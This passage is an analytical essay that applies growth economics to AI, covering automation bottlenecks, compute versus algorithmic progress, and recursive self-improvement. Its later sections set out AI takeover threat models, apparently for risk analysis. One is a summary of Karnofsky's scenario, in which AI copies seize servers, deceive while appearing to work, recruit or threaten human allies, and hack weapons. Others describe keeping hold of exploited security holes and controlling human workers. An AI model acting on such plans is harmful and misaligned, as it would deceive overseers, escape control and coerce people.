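Data centres also need power and sites. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, concludes that compute, investment and energy use can all keep growing on trend until 2030, but lists a shortage of chips or energy among the most credible reasons these trends might break. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

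Mineral deposits are more like the fixed input in the table, because the good ones run out, as they did for the Soviet steel industry. Experiments can also slow growth, because a drug trial or a test of how a battery ages takes time however many researchers there are.

Finally, there are tasks that only people are allowed to do. If the law requires a human official to approve every new power station, the number of officials limits how many can be built, but only while people can enforce the law.

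### Weak links in models of growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model in 2017 in which AI automates both production and research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold it back. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease. As automated goods become cheap, a growing share of people's spending goes to work that nobody can automate.

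Suppose that producing anything takes 100 equally demanding tasks, none of which can replace another. If AI does 50 of them at almost no cost, workers move to the other 50 and output doubles. Spread over twenty years, this adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. Automating 90 tasks would raise output tenfold, and automating 99 would raise it a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up a lot only after AI has automated the vast majority of these "weak links". He adds that the risks may arrive sooner, because someone who wants to do damage has to break only one weak link.

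Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for this pattern in American history. On individual tasks, the productivity of machines grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people, so the main benefit of automation was moving tasks to machines, which improved faster. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their Princeton talk.

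Their projections vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their projections that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls this too low and predicts at least 30 percent, because its author expects earlier automation. Their paper is marked preliminary, and its range of projections suggests that the speed of automation matters more than anything else in the model.

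Manufactured labour alone gives steady growth. Growth accelerates only if doubling all inputs more than doubles output, which happens if some of the new workers find better ways of doing things. If each doubling of capital, workers and researchers multiplies output by 2.3, output per unit of capital rises by 15 percent. With the 30 percent investment share from the earlier example, capital then grows by 8.5 percent a year instead of 7. The next doubling comes sooner and raises the growth rate again, so growth can become explosive.

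*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as roughly ten times the normal rate in rich countries today. They object that people who expect physical limits or fixed inputs to stop it rarely calculate when. The objection is fair, because the answer depends heavily on the numbers. If the fixed input in the table had a starting weight of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the ceiling on output would be about 22 times the starting level instead of 7.5 times. Either ceiling leaves room for several years of extremely fast growth.

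*Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads from task to task quickly enough.

### Automating research or automating everything

Many leaders of AI companies expect AI to raise growth mainly through research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett from early 2025, disputes this with growth accounting. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. More capital per worker accounts for about half of this growth and TFP for 0.8 percentage points. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 points, only a fifth of the total, to research and development (R&D), half of it privately funded.

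One percent more labour raises American output by about 0.6 percent, which they think is around five times the effect of one percent more R&D. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They expect AI to have its largest effect by replacing workers everywhere, in what they call a "general automation explosion". The larger economy could then allow more investment and more learning from experience.

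Research may matter more than these figures suggest, since other firms can copy a discovery without paying for it. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if R&D caused all TFP growth, the elasticity of output with respect to R&D would be about 0.3, half that of labour. This is a good argument about the economy as a whole, but it depends on past averages, and AI might change what a researcher can achieve more than what a cleaner can.

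They also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can take over research. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve handling samples, running equipment or directing studies. AI research differs because people do almost all of it on computers. OpenAI's researchers have already handed over much of their coding to AI. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly 600 dollars in late August.

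### Splitting AI progress into compute and algorithms

Growth accounting also works for AI progress itself. The compute that developers use to train a model is the main input. Algorithmic efficiency takes the place of TFP, and it doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

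Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, though data after 2024 are sparse. If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Because the factors multiply, efficiency's share of the growth is log 3 ÷ log 13.5, or 42 percent. The table shows this share for several estimates of efficiency growth.

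| | Efficiency growth a year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | 24% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6-fold | 54% |
| Ho's own best guess, February 2026 | 10-fold | 60% |
| MIRI, for catching up with existing models | 16- to 60-fold | 65–73% |

Three of the rows come from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and led both of the studies in the table, reports that the 2025 estimate ranges from 2- to 50-fold across model families, and that other methods in the same study gave 10-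 and 20-fold. His own guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

The estimates don't all measure the same thing. Developers catching up with an existing model can train on its output, so their progress looks faster than progress at the frontier. Gundlach's low figure leaves out gains from better data. Even so, the share of AI progress that comes from efficiency is less certain than TFP's share of Soviet growth in the 1960s, which ranged from a fifth to two fifths.

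Algorithmic efficiency, like TFP, is a residual, so it includes unmeasured inputs. Ho thinks most of the measured gain may come from better training data. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over a billion dollars by August 2025. Purchased data is an input, so part of what looks like intensive growth is extensive.

Another part of the measured progress in algorithms may come from compute. An earlier estimate held that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations from other studies brought it to less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest appears only when models are large. In one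 comparison that Ho describes, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the scale of frontier models, which leaves a large gap in the evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters:

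capability = (the smaller of algorithms and compute) × compute

Suppose compute is at 10 and algorithms are at 5, which gives a capability of 50. Improving the algorithms to 10 raises capability to 100, but improving them to 1,000 still leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to make use of them. An AI that invented better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would soon stop improving, just as a depot with one driver gains little from a third truck.

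### Estimating the elasticity in AI research

AI research also needs compute for experiments to test researchers' ideas. Whitfill and Wu model research as production from two inputs, compute and cognitive labour (the thinking done by people or AI copies), and ask whether adding copies could make research accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

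- If the elasticity is below 1, compute limits research effort however many copies there are. Progress can then explode only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a constant team of human researchers would also have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible.
- If the elasticity is above 1, more copies keep adding to research effort. Progress explodes if the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which they think is possible.

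One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in these years. If compute can easily replace researchers, firms should have responded by buying far more of it per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means compute per employee rises about sixfold when the relative price of labour doubles.

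They then changed one assumption, replacing compute with the number of experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models, because a realistic experiment needs more compute as models grow. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, and since it can't be negative, they read this as roughly 0. The table shows how both estimates changed with different data.

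| | Compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, the threshold for an explosion to be plausible. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could also be slightly above 1.

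The data on research compute are the weakest part. They assumed research compute was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The inputs also moved together for most of the period, as they did in the Soviet data.

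### How fast research could go on a fixed stock of chips

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an elasticity slightly below 1 may not matter for a long time. He wrote it a few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, in reply to Erdil and Barnett, who had argued that with an elasticity of 0.7, a typical figure for American manufacturing, any software-driven acceleration would fade before efficiency had risen tenfold.

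With the CES function, the fastest possible research on a fixed stock of chips, compared with today's speed, is:

maximum speed-up = (1 ÷ compute's weight)^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

Davidson assumes that compute's weight is 0.5. The column for a weight of two thirds is based instead on an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about a third of the cost of developing models goes to researchers' pay, with the rest assumed to be compute.

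| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up, weight 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, weight 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (Weitzman's estimate for Soviet industry) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. He thinks that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. With his weight of 0.5 on compute, a ceiling of at least 10 implies an elasticity above about 0.77, and he guesses that the elasticity lies between 0.83 and 1. He bases his judgement on conversations with AI researchers, not on data. The ceilings are much lower if compute has a larger weight. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

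He also questions whether manufacturing is a good guide. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital roughly doubled, while AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. Those estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips.

He argues from history that a shortage of frontier-scale experiments need not slow algorithmic progress. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so labs can run fewer experiments at that scale than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This counts against an elasticity near 0, but less so if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, much of the measured progress came from running a few old ideas at larger scale. That progress could have continued even while a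 shortage of experiments slowed the discovery of new ideas.

Running more copies also differs from making each copy more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency lets a lab run more AI research on the same chips, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. A lab that gains only efficiency ends up waiting for its human researchers. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't be used to compare that limit with the limit set by human researchers.

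### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in people or chips. Better AI has to speed up research, which improves algorithms, which improve AI. They multiply the strength of the three steps, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1. Efficiency has tripled each year while research effort also roughly tripled, so 1 percent more research effort gives about 1 percent more efficiency. The first term is 1.
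2. More capable AI raises research effort, but there is almost no evidence of how much, so they leave the second term open.
3. Higher efficiency raises capability, measured with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The third term is about 6.5.

The second term therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent.

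To see how close this is, the paper uses the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, to its later Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 percent a point, well below the threshold, and the paper's nine authors think the fourfold figure is too high. A survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the nine, found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold among technical workers, or only 2 to 4 percent a point.

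The threshold depends heavily on the disputed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year, as in Ho's 2025 study, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9 percent. At 10-fold growth it falls to 7 percent, which Anthropic's figure would meet. But research effort is probably more than tripling each year now, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

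An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model takes two steps of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost only halves. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition from a different model. Feedback amplifies itself only if it outpaces the rising difficulty of research. Progress can be rapid below this threshold, for example because companies are buying more chips, and it can also start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. So the current speed of AI progress is weak evidence of whether it has crossed the threshold.

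If feedback through software is too weak, growth in chips has to make up the difference. Suppose a country spends 1 percent of its output on AI chips and data centres and doubles the amount every year. If the rest of the economy hardly grows, the share reaches 32 percent after five years, about what the Soviet Union invested in 1980, and 64 percent after six. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the reasons to doubt an acceleration. Spending could keep doubling only if AI raised output fast enough to pay for the chips, and so far there is little sign of that. In a survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

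## Would an AI takeover depend on inputs or on innovation?

AI systems might take over without explosive economic growth if the computers, robots and weapons that people had already built gave them enough power. Some writers think a large population of AI copies could win by numbers. Others think AI systems would have to invent things that people can't match. Still others think people's decisions about where to use AI will determine the outcome.

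### Winning by numbers

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog, makes the case for numbers. Karnofsky imagines AI that is no smarter than skilled people and can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system costs far more than running it. He estimates that the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces. He then describes how the copies could win:

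1. Companies run more and more copies because it pays. The copies mostly behave well while their numbers grow.
2. Some of them get hold of property and servers that people can't shut down. They might recruit or threaten human allies who rent the servers, or take over a company's computers while appearing to work for it.
3. From there they earn money, buy more computers, and build or hack into weapons, until attacking them looks too dangerous.
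4. When they are strong enough, they act together and overpower everyone else.

Most of the growth in Karnofsky's takeover scenario is extensive, coming from more copies, more computers and more allies. His AI systems also do research, including on biological weapons, so he doesn't rule out innovation. But he claims they needn't be better at research than people are, because there would be so many of them. He also assumes that they cooperate. Large groups of AI agents have already acted together without instructions, but nobody knows whether they would in something as large and risky as a takeover.

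Software alone can't build drones or power stations, so the argument must also cover physical production. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough note, start with AI directing human workers. They guess that better instructions would double output per worker, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce, for about a tenfold increase in all. After that, robots build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but they think it could double in about a year with existing technology and plenty of AI labour. They add that many routes to takeover depend on new factories and equipment that AI controls.

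With constant technology, the number of robots keeps doubling once a year, which is extensive growth. The doublings speed up only if robots become cheaper to make. Suppose the cost halves after every three doublings, the rate Davidson and Hadshar give for the economy as a whole, and each halving doubles the growth rate. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, compared with 38 times as many if the technology stays constant. Even the 38-fold increase could be enough for a takeover.

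Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes no new technology. He uses the US government's tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017 to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. Output would double about once a year if nearly all of it went into more machines, and every 20 months if half of it did. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers.

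Binder writes about rivalry between states, not about AI systems seizing power. He says a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times its rival's production. This is true only once growth has reached that rate. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and would first have to build up its machine industries, so by his figures electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Six years after starting, the leader would have quadrupled its electricity output. A rival of the same size that started two years later would have doubled its own, so the leader would produce only twice as much.

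A comment on the EA Forum, posted with Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), says that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder's calculation begins once AI can do all human work at a competitive cost, and he writes that current systems aren't close to that.

### New weapons and people who respond

Karnofsky contrasts his argument with an older one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's argument, an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. It can then make plans that nobody foresees and design weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to defeat armies. Inputs matter much less then. If a new weapon did 100 times as much damage per dollar, an actor with 1 percent of its rival's resources could match that rival.

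*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the 2023 review of explosive growth described earlier, is more sceptical. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he compares the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did become more powerful, but railways, mines and factories had to change with them.

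AI systems might also need innovation just to keep what they had, because people would respond. Suppose a group of AI systems gets into other computers through 100 security holes. If people close a tenth of the remaining holes each month, 28 are left after a year. To keep all 100, the group has to find ten new holes a month, much as a factory has to replace worn-out machines. Extra copies help with the search, but the group finds the easiest holes first, so later ones are harder to find.

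People could also copy what AI systems invented. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that a leading country has to discover each new technology, while others can steal it, buy a sample and take it apart, or simply learn that it works. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, one published graph of how performance rose with computing power made similar systems much easier to build. Copying takes time, though, so nobody could copy a weapon that won within days.

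People would have their own AI systems to help them respond, but Karnofsky doubts this would protect them much, because those systems might side with the attackers. His argument from numbers therefore depends more on how many AI systems cooperate with each other than on how many exist.

### Permission

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system and it can't remove them by improving its own design.

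The spread of a technology can be divided into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, using it in a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion can be very slow. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

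Soviet industry also shows how slowly new technology can spread, since its institutes produced plenty of research that factories never used. But Soviet managers had strong reasons to avoid anything new, and AI companies don't. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. He also expects that if one state or country refused to let robots build more robots, another would allow it.

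A takeover might not need wide diffusion. It could be enough for AI systems to control a few data centres, a weapons programme and some robot factories, and hacking needs no permission. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can keep AI systems under control even if the systems have the wrong goals. They think this isn't particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They point out that someone could accept their view of diffusion and reject this one.

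They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters a lot here because Karnofsky's AI systems need human allies. But the systems wouldn't always have to persuade people to act against their own interests, because they could pay their allies, threaten them, or promise to treat them better after the takeover.

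### Military parity with a smaller economy

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that centralised economies fall behind when technology becomes unpredictable, as the Soviet Union did during the computer revolution. He applies this argument to AI, but his subject is productivity. No author cited here has applied the Soviet slowdown to an AI takeover, so the comparison that follows is new.

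According to Ofer, specialists in the late 1980s considered Soviet military capability to be on a par with American. The Soviet economy was only about 60 percent as large as the American one in 1977, but it matched the United States militarily because it devoted about three times as large a share of its output to defence. If the American share was 5 percent, the United States spent 5 units out of an output of 100, while the Soviet Union spent 15 percent of 60, or 9 units. An economy that devotes three times its rival's share to defence can spend as much with a third of the output.

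The calculation is rough, because Western estimates of the size of the Soviet economy varied a great deal, and a rouble of defence spending may have bought less than a dollar's worth. But it shows that an actor can threaten a rival with a larger economy, because the threat depends on how many resources the actor puts into the contest, and a mobilized economy can put in a larger share.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026, claims that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The Soviet case is evidence against this as a general rule. The American economy was about two and a half times as large as the Soviet one in 1955 and twice as large in 1965, but the United States never gained that kind of dominance. Nuclear weapons are part of the reason, because a few can deter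 an attack. AI systems with a similar deterrent could protect a base long before they could defeat everyone else, and Karnofsky makes the same point about small countries today.

Slow growth took a long time to weaken the Soviet position. If one economy has 60 percent of its rival's output and grows by 2 percent a year while the rival grows by 3, the ratio takes almost 19 years to fall to 50 percent. Someone who knew in 1980 that Soviet growth would stay slow would still have been right to take the Soviet army seriously in 1990.

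### Catching up before the inputs run out

Growth matters more for an actor that starts far behind. Suppose an AI system, or a group of them, controls 40 percent as much output as the people who oppose it. Its output grows by 12 percent a year, entirely from new inputs, and theirs grows by 2 percent. The ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.12 ÷ 1.02 = 1.098 a year, so:

years to draw level = log(1 ÷ 0.40) ÷ log(1.098) = 9.8

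If the inputs run out after eight years, the ratio reaches 0.40 × 1.098^8 = 85 percent, and it stays there if both sides then grow at 2 percent. Growth from inputs is enough to catch up only if the inputs last until the ratio reaches 100 percent.

Soviet output rose from 40 to 60 percent of American output between 1955 and 1977, a relative gain of about 1.9 percent a year. At that pace the Soviet Union would have caught up around 2005, but its growth had faded by 1980.

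An AI population might grow much faster than that, but it would probably start with far less. The table shows how many years it takes to catch up with a rival that grows by 2 percent a year.

| Starting share of the rival's output | Growing 12% a year | Growing 40% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 15 | 7 |
| 10% | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| 40% | 10 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |

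An actor starting from 1 percent could not keep adding inputs for long enough at Soviet growth rates. If it doubled every year, it would need seven years. Land, minerals and chips could probably support that, given the ceilings calculated earlier for a fixed input with a small weight. But the actor would struggle to go unnoticed for seven years, and people would have a strong reason to stop supplying the chips and power. Takeover would be much easier if people built up the AI economy themselves and only later lost control of it, as in the first step of Karnofsky's account.

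The opponents' response can matter as much as the inputs. The actor that starts at 40 percent and grows by 12 percent a year catches up in 10 years if its opponents keep growing by 2 percent. If they notice after three years and raise their growth to 8 percent, it needs more than 20 years in total. Most countries couldn't grow that fast with human workers, but they might if they had robots too.

The actor could also match its opponents' effort before its output equals theirs. If it starts with 10 percent of their output, grows by 12 percent a year and puts three times as large a share of its output into the contest, it can do this after 13 years instead of 25.

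All of this assumes that each side's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Davidson's argument about countries assumes that it does, because a larger automated economy can afford more workers and research. He uses the equation

output in year t = Y ÷ (1 − kYt)

where Y is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times current output. With k at 0.001, an economy of 60 starts by growing at 6 percent a year and an economy of 40 at 4 percent. After ten years they are at 150 and 67, and after fifteen years at 600 and 100. The smaller economy falls further behind every year, although both are growing faster and faster.

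In this case mobilizing inputs won't help a small actor catch up unless it puts much more of its output into growth than its rivals do. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, because smaller countries can trade with each other and grow as one large economy. The leading country would also have to stop the others from copying its technology, and he is unsure whether that is possible. He leaves out the possibility that the others attack first.

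AI systems acting together across many countries might already run factories on both sides of a border, so shares of national output would be a poor guide to their strength.

### Seizing control and keeping it

Seizing control depends on how strong each side is at one moment. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917, eleven years before the first Five Year Plan, so the industrial growth under the plans can't explain the takeover. AI systems might likewise take control with very little industry of their own, if they had a decisive weapon or already ran the computers that governments and armies depend on.

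AI systems that took over would need continued production to stay in control. If a fifth of the chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, an AI population would shrink to about a third of its size in five years and a tenth in ten. Chip factories and power stations need people to run them until robots can do the work. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to take years to build millions of humanoid robots even after someone has perfected the design. AI systems that took control before then would have to keep people alive and working, and those people could strike or sabotage the machines.

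Soviet planners found it hard to keep people working well, partly because it was expensive to monitor workers' effort. AI could make monitoring much cheaper. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI watches and instructs each of them in real time. They present this as a way to raise productivity, but it would be just as useful to a dictator.

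Once in control, AI systems might not need growth at all. Slow growth hurt the Soviet Union largely because it had a richer rival, and AI systems without rivals could survive stagnation for a very long time. If rivals remained, innovation would matter again. Suppose the AI systems produced 70 percent of world output and grew by 2 percent a year, while countries outside their control produced 30 percent and grew by 5 percent. Those countries would catch up in about 29 years.

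Frey's argument could apply here. He contrasts Silicon Valley, where many firms tried different things, with Zelenograd, the centre of Soviet microelectronics, where officials controlled what researchers worked on. He cites Friedrich Hayek's view that central planners can manage standard operations but lack the local knowledge to deal with new technology. Hayek's objection is weaker for AI copies, which could share what they knew far more easily than Soviet factories and ministries did. But copies of one model would probably still try similar ideas and miss the same things. Different models, or competing groups of copies, could avoid this but might be harder to keep united.

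### Evidence on whether AI systems innovate

If AI systems only add effort, they are an input like any other, though one that factories can produce. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they do more than that in some fields. According to Binder, they have begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. Their hacking abilities were strong enough that the US government put temporary export controls on a new model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. But Binder also describes AI agents as clumsy, compares one running a small shop to a child with a lemonade stand, and reports that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

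A new proof is clearly an innovation, but we can't tell from the proof alone how much came from better systems and how much from more computing. Suppose a company's AI solves 10 open problems one year and 40 the next, while the company triples the computing power it uses. If the number of solutions rises in proportion to computing power, inputs account for log 3 ÷ log 4, or 79 percent, of the increase. Binder gives no figures for computing power, so we can't do this calculation for the real proofs.

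Mathematics is also an unusually easy field for AI. A computer can check many proofs without experiments, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. A new weapon usually needs materials, tests and a factory. Hacking is closer to mathematics, since an AI system can try an attack and find out at once whether it works. If AI systems gain an advantage through innovation, it will probably appear in hacking before it appears in physical weapons.

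When a system can find new ideas by making more attempts, adding inputs produces innovation. AI systems that ran their own factories could also put those ideas to use directly, which Soviet research institutes couldn't.

New ideas take more research to find as the easy ones run out. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. AI systems that relied on innovation would also have to keep adding copies and computers, unless better AI made up for the growing difficulty.

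80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that the evidence is better for growth through more chips than for growth through better algorithms. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, which should earn almost twice as much money to spend on more chips. The revenue step is the weakest, because the ten-thousandth copy doing a job may earn much less than the first.

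Frey argues the other side by citing ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Language models grew 10,000-fold in scale between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5 percent on it, while smaller systems that searched for solutions passed 20 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified scores of 97 to 98 percent on its first version. Those scores don't prove that scale was enough, because developers also changed their training methods, and Frey himself noted that newer methods were "racing ahead". But he was wrong if he took the low score as a sign that large models were near their limit.
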